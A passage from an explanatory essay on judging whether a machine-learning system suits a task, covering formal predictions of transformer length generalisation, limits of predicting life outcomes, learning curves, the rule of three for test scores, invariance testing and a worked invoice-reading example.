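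Parity is within that limit, and steps help with it. For the string 1101, the transformer writes "even, odd, even, odd" and stops when it has written one more word than there are 1s. The last word, "odd", is the answer. Each step only compares counts and never has to look up a particular bit.

For harder problems, the obstacles are copying arbitrary text and finding the most recent value of something. Kraus and colleagues avoid both with a notation that gives every memory cell its own label and records changes instead of values. If a cell starts at 0 and the record shows two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, counting the changes is enough to establish that the cell now contains 1. Giving each move in Lights Out a name that records the state of the lights helped the plan checkers for a similar reason. With Kraus and colleagues' notation, an idealised learner can learn to simulate any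 computer program at any length.

The guarantee requires unlimited labels, but a real model has a fixed vocabulary. Still, the notation improved length generalisation in networks trained from scratch on parity, logical formulas and permutations. Using it in prompts also improved the answers of three pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

### Using the prediction

To use C-RASP, a developer needs a formal description of the task as a rule about strings. A complete specification of sorting is enough to start looking for a program, but "contains a pedestrian" is not. The description must also specify the input format, such as whether the digits are reversed in addition. If the rule is a regular language, the procedure of Yang and colleagues determines whether a program exists. Otherwise someone has to find one, and a long search without success does not prove that none exists.

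The answer also applies only to the kind of transformer the theory describes. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, do well on all 17 regular languages in the first set of tests, including the four on which transformers fail. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes a transformer that repeats the same layers, with more repetitions for harder problems. It generalised better than the standard methods on tasks such as parity, addition and copying. For a task with no C-RASP program, changing the architecture or the format may therefore be more useful than adding data.

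A favourable prediction doesn't guarantee that any particular network is correct. A very short program can sort a list by repeatedly picking the smallest number larger than the last one written. Huang and colleagues' transformers correctly sorted lists longer than those they were trained on, as the theory predicts. But only some of Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks had learned the rule that works on longer lists, though all of them looked equally good at the training length.

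## Predicting suitability from measurement

C-RASP covers only rules about strings, so it doesn't help a developer who wants a network to spot pedestrians or forecast a pupil's grades. For tasks like these, the developer has to measure whether a network is suitable, and the order of the measurements matters. For instance, collecting more training examples wastes money if the inputs don't contain the information needed to predict the answer.

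### Does the input contain the answer?

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which researchers tried to predict how American children and their families would be doing when the child was 15. Participants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected through interviews and tests in the home between the child's birth and age nine. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main carer had lost a job. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other families.

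The targets were clear, and the organisers scored every entry by the same formula:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared errors when always guessing the training average).

Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. Although 160 teams submitted valid entries, many using machine learning, the best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the best score for grades as 0.19. At that score the typical error is only 10% smaller than if the team had predicted the average grade for every child. A regression on four variables, three facts about the mother at the birth and an earlier measure of the outcome, did almost as well as the winners and better than many entries. (Comparing scores between the yes-or-no outcomes is risky, as *The InterModel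 Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out, because 23% of carers had taken job training but only 6% of families had suffered eviction.)

Those six outcomes could have been an unlucky choice, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected method did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, such as height, with an R² of 0.62, but the child's sex and height percentile at age nine were enough to reach that score. They used standard methods and left out several newer ones, so higher scores may be possible with the same data.

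### Missing information or a poor learner

A low score can mean that the inputs lack the necessary information or that the learner fails to use it. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate the two. If Y is the outcome, X the input and f(X) the prediction, then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

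The first term on the right is the irreducible error, which measures how much outcomes vary among people with identical inputs. No learner can reduce it without different inputs. The second is the learning error, the gap between the prediction and the average outcome for people with those inputs. In a task like sorting, where the input determines a single right answer, the irreducible error is zero and every mistake is learning error.

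The Challenge results suggest, but do not prove, that the inputs lacked information needed to predict the outcomes. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and the size of an error depended mostly on the family and only weakly on the method. But if 160 teams all used gradient descent to learn a secret parity of 50 bits, they would all fail too, even though the input determines the answer. The Challenge teams used more varied methods, but they all had the same 2,121 or so training cases.

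Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the best algorithm predicted. One girl had lost her father after the age-nine survey, the last one used for the predictions, and by 15 she was struggling at school. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75, because that term he took his online classes in the basement and often played video games there. Nobody could have measured either event by age nine. In another case the survey covered the right subject, but too coarsely. A girl had chosen "not very close", the lowest of four options, to describe her relationship with a mother who fought with her and sometimes threw her out of the house. The interviews don't show how much of the total error comes from such causes.

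Collecting "more data" to reduce error can therefore mean adding cases or adding variables. More cases reduce only the learning error. More variables reduce the irreducible error but can increase the learning error, because the learner then has data on fewer people with each combination of values.

Sivak and Stulp (2026), in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*, report on a Dutch contest in which more than 70 models predicted whether a person would have a child within three years. The contest nearly removed the shortage of cases, because one data set covered the whole Dutch population, but accuracy stayed modest. Models trained on a survey of far fewer people did slightly better. The survey recorded things that registers lack, such as whether people intended to have children. Even the best models fell short of the accuracy that the randomness of conception and pregnancy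 allows, so either the inputs lacked some predictive information or the models failed to learn it.

A different kind of input can help more than more of the same kind. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that predictions from essays by people born in Britain in 1958 came close to or beat predictions from genetic data or expert assessment.

Before training a system, developers can do a rough check by looking for cases with nearly identical inputs but different right answers, or by asking two experts to answer independently from the input alone. Frequent disagreement may mean that the input contains too little information or that the question has no settled answer.

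### Does error fall towards the required level?

A learning curve plots the error on fresh inputs against n, the number of training examples. According to Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, many curves look like a power law. With a floor c, below which the error never falls, the formula is

error(n) = a · n⁻ᵇ + c.

The floor, c, is hard to estimate from error rates well above it. Suppose a system is wrong on 10% of inputs after 1,000 examples and on 5% after 10,000. If c is zero, each tenfold increase in examples halves the error, and reaching 0.1% takes about 4.4 billion examples. If c is 1%, no number of examples is enough. Both curves fit the two measurements exactly, and at 100,000 examples they predict errors of 2.5% and 2.8%. In a test of 1,000 inputs, that is 25 mistakes against 28, a difference far too small to tell the curves apart.

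Many curves don't follow the formula. Viering and Loog describe some in which the error increases with more data, and conclude that no single formula fits every case. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of curves from many learners and data sets, contains more of these irregular shapes than researchers had expected. Rescaling the input variables sometimes removed the irregularity, so an irregular curve may result from poorly prepared data.

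Curves of progress over training time are no easier to extrapolate. The puzzle-solving model of Sun and colleagues eventually left its plateau, while the multiplication network of Bai and colleagues stayed on its own, and nobody could have told from watching either plateau whether it would end.

Even a curve that reaches zero describes only average error, as the faulty sorters showed.

### What a perfect test score is worth

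If a system's true error rate is p, it passes all of n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. At 95% confidence, a system with no failures in n tests may still have an error rate of up to about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

By this rule, the multiplication network's error rate could be as high as 0.3%, even though it got all 1,000 test products right. That would mean 243,000 wrong products among the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. Wei tested 50 pairs at each of the greater lengths, so the error rate at any one of them could be as high as about 6%. Showing by tests alone that a system meets the aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a catastrophic error. A single failure in n tests raises the upper limit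 on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The rule also requires tests that are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs the system receives in use. Ten thousand rewordings of 20 questions are not 10,000 independent tests. If developers fix the failures and run the same tests again, they can't count a result with no failures.

Random tests are a poor way to find rare systematic errors. If a system always fails on a kind of input that makes up one in 1,000, a random test of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of including none of them. The comparisons "greater than" and "greater than or equal to" differ only when the two numbers are equal. A random test needs about 13 billion pairs of 32-bit numbers to have a 95% chance of including an equal pair, while someone who thinks of that case can test it immediately.

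It is therefore better to divide the inputs into kinds and test each separately. If 300 tests of one kind produce no errors, the rule limits the error rate on that kind to about 1%, however rare that kind is in use. This method covers only the kinds that somebody has thought of.

### Changes that should not matter

Testers can find neglected kinds of input by altering ordinary inputs in ways whose effect on the right answer is known. Shuffling a list, for example, should not change its sorted version. A tester can also replace each number by its rank plus 40, so that the smallest becomes 41 and the next 42. This keeps the numbers in the same relative order, so a system that sorted the original list should also sort the new one. A list of 16 numbers becomes a shuffled run from 41 to 56, which is the kind of input the faulty sorters get wrong. The tester can therefore find the fault without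 already suspecting that close numbers cause it. For tasks harder than sorting, this kind of comparison can expose a mistake even when nobody knows the right answer.

Google researchers applied a similar idea to leading language models in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 prompts that are easy for people, grouped into families of four closely related versions. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

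The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When they had to answer consistently across repeated runs and related versions of the prompts, they averaged 85.8%. The gap between the two four-try measures ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable model to 80.1 for the least. Some of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent tries all right only 89% of the time.

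The errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Repeated attempts and voting can correct occasional mistakes, but they don't help when a model misreads the same picture every time.

The scores do not estimate how often models fail on easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong. The method is more useful to a developer than the percentages. A single-try score of 97% could belong to a system that fails only on one supplier's invoices, or to one that occasionally fails on any supplier's.

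### Forecasting from a task's demands

Testing every possible task this thoroughly would be slow, so it would help to predict the result from a description of the task. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) wrote rubrics for rating tasks from 0 to "5 or more" on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science. They used GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

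The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, so abilities and demands are comparable. For example, one 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It was tested on two sets of problems that both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. It got 90.5% right on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems where a typical question demands level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, and 13.3% right on a set of olympiad problems with demands around 4 and 5.

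Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the ratings to forecast whether the language model would answer each question correctly. Its score is the chance that it gave a higher forecast to a question the language model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. The simple model scored 0.84 on questions like those in training, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to make the same forecasts from the question text also scored 0.84 on familiar questions, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. According to the study's 2025 preprint, fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor, while training the simple model took four seconds on a laptop chip.

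At 0.75, the forecasts put one pair in four in the wrong order. They are accurate enough to help choose which of several models to try, but much too weak to decide which individual answers to trust. The predicted probabilities were off by only about four percentage points on average, even on new benchmarks, so the method is better at estimating how many answers will be wrong than at identifying which ones.

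The preprint also reports a larger decline on new benchmarks for reasoning models (0.05 to 0.11) than for the others (0.01 to 0.06). The researchers attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions in their collection. All the leading models now reason before answering, so this is the result that most needs repeating on current systems. *Scales++* (2025) uses the ratings to choose small sets of test questions, which suggests that other researchers find them informative, but it is not an independent test of the forecasts.

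Ratings of demand could also miss difficulties peculiar to language models, such as GPT-4's trouble with sorting words in reverse alphabetical order. Zhou and colleagues include a scale for how unusual a question is, which should catch some of these cases. Their scales apply only to text, so they would not have predicted the visual errors in Humanity's First Exam.

### Can people tell?

Most people decide what to give a model based on what it has done well before. In 2024, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people who saw a model's answer to one question changed their expectations about another. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it.

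A stronger model can make more mistakes in use than a weaker one. Suppose a weak model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions, and users, who know its limits fairly well, give it only those 60. It makes no mistakes. A stronger model can answer 90, but its successes lead users to give it all 100, so it makes ten mistakes.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues observed the harm from misplaced trust in a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed about 12% more of them, worked about 25% faster and produced better results. The researchers also set a business case in which the spreadsheet seemed to give the answer, but the interview notes showed that the spreadsheet was misleading. About 84% of the consultants without GPT-4 solved the case, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it.

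Both experiments used models that are now far out of date, and a current model might well solve the business case. But the uneven boundary they describe, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the "jagged frontier", remains. Humanity's First Exam accepted only prompts on which a leading model's failure would look absurd given its other abilities, and Kelly and colleagues still found hundreds of them in 2026. Because they did not ask ordinary users to predict the models' answers, their results show that surprising failures remain but not how often those failures mislead people.

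### A rubric from 2017

Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell tried to replace such impressions with a checklist. In a 2017 article in *Science*, they listed eight signs that a task suits machine learning:

- the inputs and outputs are well defined
- large sets of digital examples exist or can be created
- goals are clear and feedback is available
- the task needs no long chains of reasoning that depend on varied background knowledge or common sense
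- nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision
- users can tolerate errors and don't need a provably correct answer
- the rule to be learned doesn't change quickly
- the task needs no special dexterity or mobility.

The reasoning criterion is now the least reliable. It would have ruled out research mathematics, where AI systems have since written proofs of millions of lines. Large sets of examples are also less necessary, because a model pretrained on general text can often do a new task from a written instruction. But clear feedback has become more valuable, because a program that checks answers can now supply the rewards for training.

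Tolerance for error is no longer required where a sound check can reject wrong answers. Without such a check, it matters as much as it did in 2017.

The list also had a gap from the start, because none of its eight criteria directly covers whether the input contains enough information to predict the output. The Dutch birth contest had well-defined inputs and outputs, a whole population of examples and a clear score, but the predictions were still only modestly accurate.

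### One task from start to finish

Suppose a company wants a network to read the amount due from scanned invoices and pay it automatically, and will accept one wrong payment in 1,000.

Two clerks first read the same 1,000 scans independently. They disagree on six, all with the bottom of the page cut off. Even a perfect learner would have to guess on these, and six in 1,000 is already above the limit. The company changes the task so the system can reject a scan and ask for another.

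It then trains a small network on its own invoices. The error is 2% after 2,000 examples and 1% after 8,000. If quadrupling the data keeps halving the error, reaching 0.1% will take about 800,000 invoices, but the company has only 30,000. So it instead tries a large model already trained on images and text. The large model makes no mistakes on 3,000 random invoices, which puts its error rate at no more than about 0.1%.

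The demand scales don't cover images, but the concentration of visual errors in Humanity's First Exam is a reason to test the model more closely on them. The testers tilt the scans, move the total to another corner, and turn some invoices into credit notes by putting a minus sign in front of the amount. The model misses the minus sign and pays suppliers who owe the company money. Only one document in 2,000 is a credit note, so the random test had a 22% chance of containing none. The company sends all credit notes to a clerk.

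After some months without a wrong payment, a manager suggests using the same model to read payment terms in contracts. Its record with invoices is only weak evidence that it would read contracts correctly, and the new task needs its own tests, starting with whether two lawyers agree on what the terms are. Meanwhile, the clerks check 300 random invoices every month. If a new supplier's layout raises the error rate to 1%, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake that month.
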